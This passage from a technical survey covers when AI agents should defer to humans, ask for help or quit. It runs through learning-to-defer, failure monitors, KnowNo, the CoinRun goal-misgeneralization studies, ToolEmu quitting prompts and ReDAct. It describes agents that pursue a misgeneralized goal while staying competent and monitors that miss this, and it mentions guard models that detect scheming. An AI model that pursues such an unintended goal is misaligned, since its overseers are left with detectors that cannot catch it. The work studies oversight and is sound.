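Here $f_y(x)$ is the share of the network's output given to the correct answer $y$, and $f_{\text{defer}}(x)$ is the share given to deferring. The second term rewards deferral only when the human's answer $m$ is right. Suppose the model's best answer is right with 70% probability and the human's with 90%. At the minimum of this loss, the best answer gets a share of $0.7/1.9 = 37\%$ and "defer" gets $0.9/1.9 = 47\%$, so the system defers.

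Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialise in the cases that aren't deferred to the human. This can help a small model, which may do badly on every case if it has to cover them all.

Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, with a simulated expert whose answers came from real annotators. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. A system that compared separate estimates of the model's and the expert's confidence reached 95.1% and deferred on 21% of images. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% but deferred on 48%. For every 1,000 images, it made 12 fewer errors and deferred about 278 more times, so it was the better choice only if preventing one error was worth more than about 23 extra deferrals.

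Combining a model with a human can also make decisions less fair. In a test on offensive tweets, the model wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert, but 45 points for a system that chose between the two by comparing their confidence. Anyone deploying such a system should therefore check the combined system as well as its parts.

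*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that when the available models are limited in form, minimising Mozannar and Sontag's loss may not find a combination of classifier and deferral rule that makes no errors, even when one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, each of which may be a human or another model. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert also has a fee, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

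A clerk might cost 5 euros per decision and err 2% of the time, while a lawyer costs 60 euros and errs 0.1% of the time. When an error costs 1,000 euros, the clerk's expected cost is 25 euros and the lawyer's is 61. When an error costs 10,000 euros, the clerk's rises to 205 and the lawyer's only to 70.

All these methods need records of what the human decided and what the right answer was. They also treat each case as a single prediction, whereas an agent can ask for help at any step of a run, including after it has caused harm.

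### Failures that a human can still prevent

A threshold on $p$ does not account for how much a human could help. Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of failing in each of two cases. In one, it has entered the wrong account number but has not yet submitted the payment, so a clerk can fix the problem in a minute. In the other, it has already sent the money to a fraudster and is writing emails to get it back, and a clerk can do little to help.

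The missing quantity is the intervention value, meaning how much better the outcome is likely to be if someone steps in now than if nobody does. With the costs above, it is

$$V = (p-q)L - c$$

Asking the clerk is worth $0.78 \times 1000 - 5 = 775$ euros if the clerk would fail in 2% of cases like the first, but it loses 5 euros if the clerk would fail in 80% of cases like the second.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much using the wrong quantity matters in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. They replayed each of the agent's runs up to a chosen step, then compared letting the agent continue from that state, handing over to an expert planner, and ending the run. Success earned 1 point and failure lost 1. Handing over deducted 0.05 points, each step deducted 0.01, and ending the run scored 0.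 The results showed the best choice at each step, and a rule's regret is the average number of points it loses compared with that choice.

The usual approach chooses an action by comparing the predicted probability of failure with thresholds, and it had a regret of 0.506. Even when the thresholds were chosen using the test results, the regret was 0.275. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues changed only what the predictor learned to estimate, keeping the same 26 input features and type of predictor.

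| Quantity the predictor estimated | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Score if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| Gain from handing over instead of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Score if the expert took over | 0.094 |
| Scores for continuing and for handing over, separately | 0.069 |

The last row used a slightly different rule to choose the action because it had two estimates to compare. The gain from handing over did worse than the expert's score because it contains no information about quitting. If continuing would score $-1.2$ and handing over $-1.1$, the gain is positive, but quitting is better than both because it scores zero.

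Calibration alone doesn't determine whether an agent should hand a decision to a human or quit. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the probability scale. A strictly increasing recalibration changes the probabilities but not the order of the cases, so the two kinds of case stay mixed. In one test, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

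A threshold on $p$ is still the right rule if help works equally well in every case. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and asking for help loses 0.1 but always succeeds. A wrong answer therefore scores 1.5 points less than a correct one, so the agent should ask when $p$ exceeds $0.1/1.5 = 1/15$, as the basic rule implies.

Another test used 300 new household tasks, and this time the controllers chose at every step whether to continue, quit or hand over to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

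| Rule | Tasks handed over | Successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Decide by predicted failure | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |
| Decide by predicted outcomes of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |

The rule based on outcomes succeeded more often with fewer handovers, but it scored only 0.03 higher than quitting at once. The gains also varied between tasks. They were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, and on one of these sets the gain could have been due to chance.

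No humans took part, and the method depends on replaying a run from the same point with different actions, which the shop could do in a simulation but not with a real customer. The shop could instead send a random half of its uncertain cases to staff, let the agent finish the rest, and compare the results. It could then estimate the average benefit of asking staff about each type of case, provided it was willing to let the agent handle some doubtful cases without help.

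### Interventions that disrupt successful runs

When a monitor predicts failure, many systems warn the agent or undo its last action and then let it continue, rather than handing the task to a human. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that such interventions can do more harm than good even if the predictions are accurate.

A small language model trained to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run. The table shows success rates without interventions and with undone actions, after calibration of the predictor. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA tests general assistants that use the web and other tools.

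| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 12.2% | 5.8% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 68.7% | 34.4% → 27.8% | 14.7% → 15.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 15.8% |

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned it and began an unnecessary search. This triggered more interventions, and the agent seldom recovered.

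To describe the trade-off, let $r$ be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. If the agent fails with probability $p$ when left alone, the success rate changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d$$

which is positive when $p > d/(r+d)$. This is the basic cost rule without the cost of asking, because the chance of failure after an intervention is $q = p(1-r) + (1-p)d$.

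In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, $r$ was about 12%, and $d$ was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, which came from the uncalibrated predictor's warnings. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying interventions.

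Better prediction of which runs will fail would help only a little. On HotpotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, if someone could always tell which was better. Running a task twice is reasonable for answering a question but not for making a payment.

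These figures apply more to warning an agent than to asking a person. If a clerk who took over refunds rescued 80% of the cases that would have failed and ruined 1% of those that would have succeeded, the threshold would be about 1.2%, before counting the cost of the clerk's time. These numbers are illustrative, and a shop would have to measure its own. A clerk who only sends the agent a comment may disrupt its work just as an automatic warning does.

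A monitor can also have a high AUROC because it identifies difficult tasks rather than failing runs, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and fail 90% of the time, while the others fail 10% of the time. A monitor that only identifies the hard tasks has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task.

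The right response to an alarm depends on why the run is failing. A second attempt may fix a run that went wrong by chance, but a hard task may need a specialist. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions with the same number of attempts allowed for each.

### What a novelty score adds

An OOD score can indicate when the estimate of $p$ is unreliable, although the score isn't part of the cost rule. Suppose the refund agent's records show a 0.5% error rate on kettles and toasters. This is below the 1% threshold, so the agent acts alone. When the first refund request for a parasol arrives, the software may still report 0.5%, even though the records include no parasols.

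The case for asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar is that all the quantities in the cost rule are estimated from experience, which is thinnest in new situations. Errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because the agent acts alone when its estimate of $p$, the chance of a mistake, is low, including when that estimate is far too low. Its estimate of $L$, the loss from a mistake, may also be wrong, for example if the parasol has a dangerous fault that nobody at the shop has considered. A novelty rule needs only a collection of familiar cases and a threshold. Asking can also help with later cases, a benefit the cost rule omits when it considers one case at a time. For example, a clerk's answer about the first parasol may help with the next hundred.

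The argument for a rule based on expected loss is that novelty doesn't measure how likely the agent is to fail or how much damage a failure would do. A rule based on novelty would never send staff the familiar orders in which the agent miscounts parcels, but it would send them many harmless cases, like the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' tests. Staff would then have less time for the cases that matter. Asking staff about an unfamiliar parasol request may also achieve little if they know no more about parasols than the agent does.

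For an agent that takes actions with very different consequences, expected loss is the better basis for the rule, with novelty used to correct $p$. Suppose a detector's score implies a probability $u$ that a request is of a new type, and the agent has failed on 20% of new types in the past. Then

$$p = (1-u)\times 0.5\% + u\times 20\%$$

and the agent should ask once $u$ exceeds about 2.6%.

The 20% is a guess about types of request that nobody has seen. A more cautious shop could let the agent act alone only when similar past cases show that $p$ is below the threshold. By the rule of three, the 1% threshold requires about 300 similar cases without a failure. If an error costs 10,000 euros, the threshold falls to 0.55% and requires about 545 cases. If an error costs 50 euros, fewer than 30 are enough. The agent would therefore need less experience to issue store credit than to make a bank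 transfer. But staff would have to decide which past cases count as similar, and if an embedding placed parasols next to umbrellas, the agent could act alone based on the wrong evidence.

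## Requests for help tested on robots, games and language model agents

To apply the cost rule, a shop needs to know how often its agent and its staff each make errors, and what an error costs. Researchers have mostly tried triggers for asking for help that need less information, such as a low probability for the agent's chosen action. They have tested these triggers on robots, in a video game and on language model agents.

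### Asking when several actions are plausible

A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language often has to guess what a person meant. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, a wrong guess may start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that has the robot ask for help when it is unsure what the person meant and otherwise proceed alone.

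A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". It then gives the list to the same model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. Comparing the probabilities of the full sentences works less well, because a long sentence tends to have a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning.

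Conformal calibration then sets a threshold. For each held-out scenario, a person marks the correct option $y$, and the program computes $1 - f(x)_y$, where $f(x)_y$ is the model's probability for that option. The usual conformal rank for the tolerated failure rate picks out one of these scores as $\hat{q}$. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps the options

$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat{q} \,\}$$

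If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows a person the remaining options, and the person chooses one or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

Suppose there are 99 held-out scenarios, the tolerated failure rate is 15%, and the 85th smallest score is 0.80. KnowNo then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The table shows invented probabilities for two instructions and omits option E.

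| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Two options pass the threshold for the first instruction, so the robot asks which bowl to use. Only one option passes for the second instruction, so the robot acts without asking.

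The correct option drops out only if its probability is below 0.20, which has at most a 15% chance of happening in a scenario like the held-out ones. If the correct option remains, either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. The robot therefore ends up with the right plan at least 85% of the time, provided the person always answers correctly.

That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the one set they had, so they used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, which makes the guarantee hold with 99% confidence. For a 15% target, they calibrated at about 11%. For tasks with several steps, they treated the whole task as one case and used the step where the correct option had its lowest probability. Labelling 400 such tasks took about four hours.

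Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One worked in an office kitchen, where some instructions were ambiguous and others potentially unsafe. The other sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. They compared KnowNo with a rule that selects options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They set that level so that both rules found the right plan equally often.

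| Robot and rule | Right plan | Task completed | Runs with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, comparison rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, comparison rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but a person had to be available in 92% of runs. In the kitchen, the robot found the right plan in 87% of runs but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses and that the text describes the scene correctly, so it doesn't cover a dropped bowl or an object the camera missed.

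The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of content. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, while the share of runs with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%. A poor model therefore takes more of the person's time, but the error rate stays within its limit.

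KnowNo's guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, because the new scenarios are not exchangeable with the calibration scenarios. Suppose the robot moves to a home where the plastic bowls belong to the dog. The model may assign a probability of 0.95 to serving a resident's food in one of those bowls. Only that option passes the threshold, so the robot proceeds without asking. Its error rate can therefore exceed 15% even if it asks for help as often as before.

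KnowNo also counts every wrong plan as one failure, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a block on the wrong side of a table. Under a rule that weighs errors by the harm they do, the robot should ask about the microwave at a much lower probability of error.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids gaps and enemies, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it to a random place, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralization: the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use.

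The failure is a hard test for a detector because the agent stays competent. Plaut explains that it still jumps over walls and avoids enemies. The training levels are also compatible with both goals, so the agent cannot tell from them whether to seek the coin or the wall. A supervisor could tell the agent which goal is correct if it asked.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested when an agent should ask a supervisor for help. They ran the agent on 1,000 game levels where the coins had been moved. A second agent, trained on levels of this kind, acted as the supervisor. Each time the first agent asked for help, the supervisor took one action and then handed back control.

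Rules based on the agent's action probabilities did better than never asking for help, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a one-class detector, which learns only from familiar examples. It did better than those rules, especially with the agent's internal features as input. But a rule that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the action-based rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

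In newer results from 2026, which Plaut summarises, the supervisor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent handed over. The baseline this time was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Two simple rules did best. The agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability under one rule, and with a fixed probability at each step under the other. An ensemble and the one-class detectors did not beat the baseline.

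Asking for help when action probability is low worked better than in 2024, probably because the form of help changed. Previously, an agent that asked late, at the wall, got help with only a single action. In the newer setup, a supervisor who takes over at the wall can still go back for the coin.

The fixed-probability rule works as a timer. If the agent asks with probability $q$ at each step, the probability that it has asked by step $t$ is

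$$1-(1-q)^t$$

With $q = 1\%$, an agent that reaches the coin in 30 steps has a 26% chance of having asked for help, and one that is still playing after 300 steps has a 95% chance. A level ends when the agent reaches the coin but not when it reaches the wall, so long levels are mostly those in which the agent has missed the coin. Most requests therefore occur in the runs that need them, even though the rule uses no information about the screen.

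Plaut points out that this works only because the wrong goal is neutral. An agent at the wall loses nothing while it waits. Suppose that touching the wall, at step 40, killed the character. With $q = 1\%$, only 33% of the runs heading for the wall would have asked in time. Raising $q$ to about 7% would bring this to 95%, but an agent about to reach a coin at step 20 would then also have a 77% chance of asking before it got there. Using low action probability as the alarm would probably fail too if, as in the 2024 study, the alarm went off only at the wall. For the refund agent, the equivalent of touching the wall might be paying a fraudster in the third step.

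Trinh and colleagues also investigated why the detectors missed the coin. They trained two more rules on the test levels, which nobody could do in practice, to find out how good a rule could be. The first used the raw image and triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and in none when it wasn't. The second used only the agent's internal features and triggered requests in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

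Both rules beat every other method, and even the supervisor playing alone. But the second rule did not react to the coin, which suggests that the agent's features do not represent it. During training, the agent could earn its reward by running right, so it never needed to recognise a coin. The image classifier that had never learned to separate dogs from cats had the same weakness. A detector that uses such features cannot detect that the coin has moved. The raw image contains the coin, but the coin occupies few pixels, and the one-class detector did only slightly better than the action-based rules when it used the raw image.

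Varying the coin's position during training is also a simpler remedy for the failure in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. If developers can guess what will vary, varying it in training may work better than building a detector. Requests for help matter most for changes that developers did not anticipate, and CoinRun tests only one such change.

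### Quitting risky tasks

An agent that has no human to ask for help can still stop. Plaut and three colleagues tested this fallback on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model imitates the tools, so mistakes do no real damage. Another language model scores each run for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

Twelve models ran every task with three prompts, for a total of 5,184 runs. The first was ToolEmu's ordinary prompt. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information about its instructions or situation, or lacked the knowledge to judge the consequences. A colleague who did not know the details of the experiment wrote the third prompt, which reduces the risk that the researchers fitted it to the tasks.

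| Change from the ordinary prompt | Option to quit | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| Helpfulness | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The precise instructions raised safety by 0.40 points on average and barely reduced helpfulness. (Plaut writes that they caused the smaller loss of helpfulness, but his table shows the reverse.) The safety gain was larger, at 0.64 points, for the commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, though some of these also lost more helpfulness.

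It is unclear how much of the gain came from quitting. The precise instructions also mention negative consequences and acting "carefully and safely", which might make a model more careful even if it never quit. Separating the two effects requires a control prompt that mentions safety but not quitting. The experiment lacked one, but Plaut plans to add it. The shorter prompt is a partial check because it mentions quitting but not safety, so its gain of 0.17 points is better evidence for the effect of quitting than the remaining 0.23.

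The scores come from a language model's judgement on one benchmark, so they may not apply to a real shop. An average score can also hide the consequences of quitting. For example, an agent that stops after cancelling an order but before refunding it leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started. A customer whose case the agent abandons still needs an answer, so a real shop would have to notify staff when the agent quits.

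### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) sends requests for help to another language model. A small, cheap model acts by default and hands single steps to a larger one. At each step, the small model reasons in writing and then names an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the larger model reads the situation, reasons from scratch and chooses an action. The system always takes the larger model's action, and the small model resumes at the next step.

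To choose an uncertainty score, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 100 runs in the simulated household ALFWorld and used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to label each of the 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. It marked 856 as incorrect. The average improbability of the tokens in the action separated incorrect from correct steps with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.616 for the tokens in the written reasoning. Actions can be worded in fewer ways than reasoning can, which may explain the difference.

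They set the threshold so that the recorded runs would average five requests each. The threshold therefore controls the number of requests but does not guarantee anything about errors. The actual number differs somewhat from the target because each action by the larger model changes the situations the small model faces afterwards.

The table gives results for 400 household tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The random rule had the same target number of requests.

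| Rule | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random steps to the large model | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Uncertain steps to the large model | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Handing the uncertain steps, about 15% of the total, to the large model matched that model's performance at 36% of its cost. But most of the improvement came from using a better model occasionally, since handing over steps at random achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points. The other 3.8 points could be due to chance for this pair of models, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random handovers in every combination they tested.

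On MiniGrid, a game where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the same pair completed 95.0% of tasks with uncertainty-based requests and 93.0% with random ones. In this game, the pair did not match GPT-5.2 alone, which completed 99.0%.

In the household tasks, most requests came late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. The agent at the wall in CoinRun showed the same pattern. A late request does little harm in a simulated kitchen where the agent can still find the right cupboard, but a late request about a bank transfer may be useless.

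When a request goes to a large model instead of a person, the answer comes within seconds at any hour, and five requests per run cause no fatigue. The requests in the household tasks added about 2 cents per task. With $c$ so small, the cost rule depends almost entirely on whether the large model is more likely to be right than the small one.

However, the larger model receives the same text as the smaller one. It may reason better or recall more facts, but it can't determine which bowl the person meant, and it can't authorise a 350-euro refund. It may also share the smaller model's mistakes if both learned from similar data. A shop could use a larger model for difficult cases within the agent's authority and send staff only those that need permission or private information. ReDAct does not distinguish between these two kinds of case, because a single uncertainty score triggers every request.

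### Learning online when support helps

KnowNo limits errors and ReDAct limits requests. A framework from June 2026 attempts to do both. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, aim for as few requests as possible while limiting the share of useful requests that the agent fails to make. They call this share the missed-support error:

$$\frac{\text{cases where support would have helped and the agent acted alone}}{\text{cases where support would have helped}}$$

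Support may come from a person, a database or another model. For questions with a definite answer, it "would have helped" if the agent answered wrongly without it and would have answered correctly with it.

The missed-support error differs from the agent's overall error rate. Suppose the refund agent alone would fail on 100 of 1,000 requests, and a clerk could rescue 60 of them. With a missed-support error of 20%, the agent doesn't ask for help on 12 of those 60. The 40 requests the clerk couldn't rescue also fail, which brings the total to 52 failures. A limit on missed support applies only to the 12, not to the 40.

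Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is to ask for support when the probability that it would help exceeds a threshold. This criterion is close to the intervention value, but it doesn't weight different mistakes separately. The probability is unknown in practice, so the method uses a score $s_t$ for each case $t$ and adjusts the threshold $\lambda_t$ as cases arrive.

The adjustment faces a difficulty that KnowNo avoids with its labelled scenarios. If the agent acts alone, nobody finds out whether support would have helped. The method therefore always asks when the score reaches the threshold, and also asks in a small random share $\mu$ of the other cases. If $p_t$ is the probability of asking, the update is

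$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t a_t}{p_t}\left[(1-p_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t<\lambda_t\} - \alpha\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the agent asked, $g_t$ is 1 if support helped, $\alpha$ is the target for the missed-support error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_t<\lambda_t\}$ is 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

With $\alpha = 20\%$, $\mu = 10\%$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a threshold of 0.50, the agent asks for help on a case that scores 0.70. If support helps, the threshold rises by $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$, which makes future requests slightly rarer. If the agent randomly asks about a case that scores 0.30 and support helps, the threshold falls by $0.01 \times 10 \times (0.9-0.2) = 0.07$. The agent checks only one in ten low-scoring cases, so each one is weighted by 10. The threshold doesn't change when support doesn't help or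 the agent doesn't ask.

These movements balance when about 22% of the cases where support would help score below the threshold. The agent still asks for support in a tenth of those, so it misses 20% of all the cases where support would help, which is the target.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how cases arise, so it survives the distribution shift that would invalidate KnowNo's. After $N$ cases in which support would have helped, the missed-support error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

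$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{8L}{\mu N}} + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{6+4L}{3\mu}\right)$$

where $L$ is the natural logarithm of $4/\delta$. The extra terms shrink slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, they add 77 percentage points after 1,000 such cases and still add 6 after 100,000. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole sequence. If the shop starts to sell parasols, the agent may miss many useful requests until the threshold has adapted, and an average cannot undo payments that it made in the meantime.

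Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and competition mathematics, using three models from 2025 or earlier. For comparison, they also had each model decide for itself when to seek support. The table shows how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made that decision.

| Task | Support would help | Model asked | Useful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
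| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Questions about tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% |
| Household plans | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |

In mathematics, the model requested support on 65% of problems, although support would have corrected a wrong answer in only 4%. In diagnosis, it requested support in nearly half the cases but failed to do so in more than half of those where support would have helped. These results suggest that letting a model decide when to request support is a poor way to allocate a person's time, at least with these models.

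The adaptive threshold brought the missed-support error close to its target in all 12 combinations of model and task, much better than the worst case in the proof. The number of requests depended on the score. A model's stated confidence worked erratically and sometimes led to more requests than letting the model decide. A score learned from an embedding of the question, updated after each request, needed fewer requests in all 12 combinations. Adding the stated confidence to that score helped where the confidence was informative and hurt where it was misleading.

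To compare the methods fairly, Kiyani and colleagues set each target to the share of useful requests that the model had missed by itself. For one small model, this was 71% in both diagnosis and mathematics. The tests therefore show that the method wastes fewer requests at the same miss rate, but not how many requests a strict target such as 5% would require.

The error measure also leaves out cases that support makes worse. Follow-up questions and test results corrected the small model's diagnosis in 10.6% of cases, but its accuracy still fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so the extra information must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 11.1% of cases. The same calculation for Gemini in mathematics shows that support corrected its answer on 4.2% of problems and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 2.8%. Interventions had a similar effect in the runs that Vasudev and colleagues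 studied. A shop would need to count both kinds of change before concluding that asking was worthwhile.

### What triggered the requests

| Test | Trigger | Who or what answered | Did any trigger measure unfamiliarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | More than one plausible option | A person who, by assumption, never errs | No |
| CoinRun | Low action probability, elapsed time or an OOD score | Another agent | Yes, the OOD scores |
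| Selective quitting | The model's judgement of risk and missing information | Nobody | No |
| ReDAct | Low probability of the proposed action | A larger model | No |
| Support framework | Estimated chance that support would help | Stored case details, a database or a stronger model | No |

Only the CoinRun studies tested triggers designed to recognise unfamiliar situations, and those triggers did no better than asking for help at random. This counts more against those detectors than against asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The rule trained on the test levels learned to ask when the coin was in view, and it beat every ordinary method. A detector that recognised the misplaced coin could therefore have been very useful, but nobody had one that worked without access to the test levels.

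The triggers in KnowNo and ReDAct activate when a model spreads its probability over several actions, so neither activates when the model misjudges a new situation with high confidence. For example, if a customer returns one of a parasol's two parts and the refund agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to a full refund, KnowNo would keep only that option and ReDAct would leave the step to the small model. A prompt about quitting would help only if the agent recognised that it lacked information.

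The support framework would also send few of these cases to a clerk if their scores were low, but its random requests do not depend on the score. With $\mu = 10\%$, the first parasol case to reach a clerk would be about the tenth on average. The clerk's correction would then lower the threshold and raise the scores of similar cases in future. A shop that sells parasols may be able to accept nine wrong refunds before that happens, but the framework would be unsuitable for an action that must never go wrong.

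## The argument for asking when unfamiliar, and what has been proved

In the CoinRun tests, triggers that measured unfamiliarity did no better than asking at random. The case for asking in unfamiliar situations therefore rests mostly on argument and on mathematical proofs. Plaut makes the argument in four steps:

1. Training cannot cover every situation an agent will meet.
2. In some new situations, the training data are compatible with several conflicting actions, so the agent cannot work out which is right.
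3. People cannot check every action of every agent.
4. The agent should therefore recognise unfamiliar situations itself, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

### Broader training

Plaut gives two reasons for the first step. A general setting contains too many possible situations to train on, and the world changes, so an agent may meet a situation that did not exist during its training. Both are hard to dispute. But agents can also behave well in situations that training did not cover, as language models do with almost every long message they read. The first step therefore matters only if uncovered situations often lead to failures. Plaut cites several such failures. For example, neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays performed worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

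One reply is that broader training will eventually make such failures rare enough to ignore, and some evidence supports this. In another study that Plaut cites, face classifiers trained on a racially balanced dataset did better overall, and more evenly across groups, than the same kind of classifier trained mostly on white faces. More varied training data also helped Feng and colleagues' guard models recognise scheming, but barely helped with insecure code. Plaut agrees that broader training probably helps but denies that it can ever be complete.

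Whether incomplete training is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose broader training reduces the refund agent's error rate on new types of request from 20% to 2%. Under the cost rule, with the same costs as before, the threshold for asking is 1% when an error costs 1,000 euros, so the agent should still ask about a new type. When an error costs 50 euros, the threshold is 10.5%, so the agent no longer needs to ask. As generalisation improves, the agent can therefore stop asking about requests where mistakes are cheap long before it can stop asking about those where mistakes are expensive.

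### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut's example for the second step is the coffee robot that learned on clear counters and then finds a vase in its way. Let $R_1$ be a goal that includes keeping vases intact and $R_2$ a goal that ignores them. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on a clear counter, so the demonstrations $D$ are equally probable under each, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

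The odds after training are the same as before it, however many demonstrations there are.

But the formula also shows a weakness in the example, because the answer then depends on the robot's starting odds. A robot controlled by a large pretrained model starts with useful odds, since its training text includes many accounts of people upset about broken vases, so it would probably avoid the vase without asking. The ambiguity is harder to remove when the answer depends on facts about particular people that no web page records, such as whether this vase is due to be thrown away or whether the shop's owner wants to make an exception for a loyal customer.

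A cautious robot also may not need to know what the vase is worth. If it can reach around the vase in five extra seconds, that is less trouble than asking a question. It needs to ask only when every reasonable action depends on the answer, such as when the vase blocks the only route to the mug.

### Limits of constant supervision

For the third step, Plaut argues that agents will outnumber the people available to oversee them, and that people may respond too slowly to approve each action. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, each request takes 20 steps, and a clerk needs 10 seconds to check a step. Checking every step would take about 56 hours of work a day, enough to occupy seven full-time clerks. If the agent instead asked a clerk about 65 requests a day, and each took two minutes to answer, one clerk could answer them all in just over two hours.

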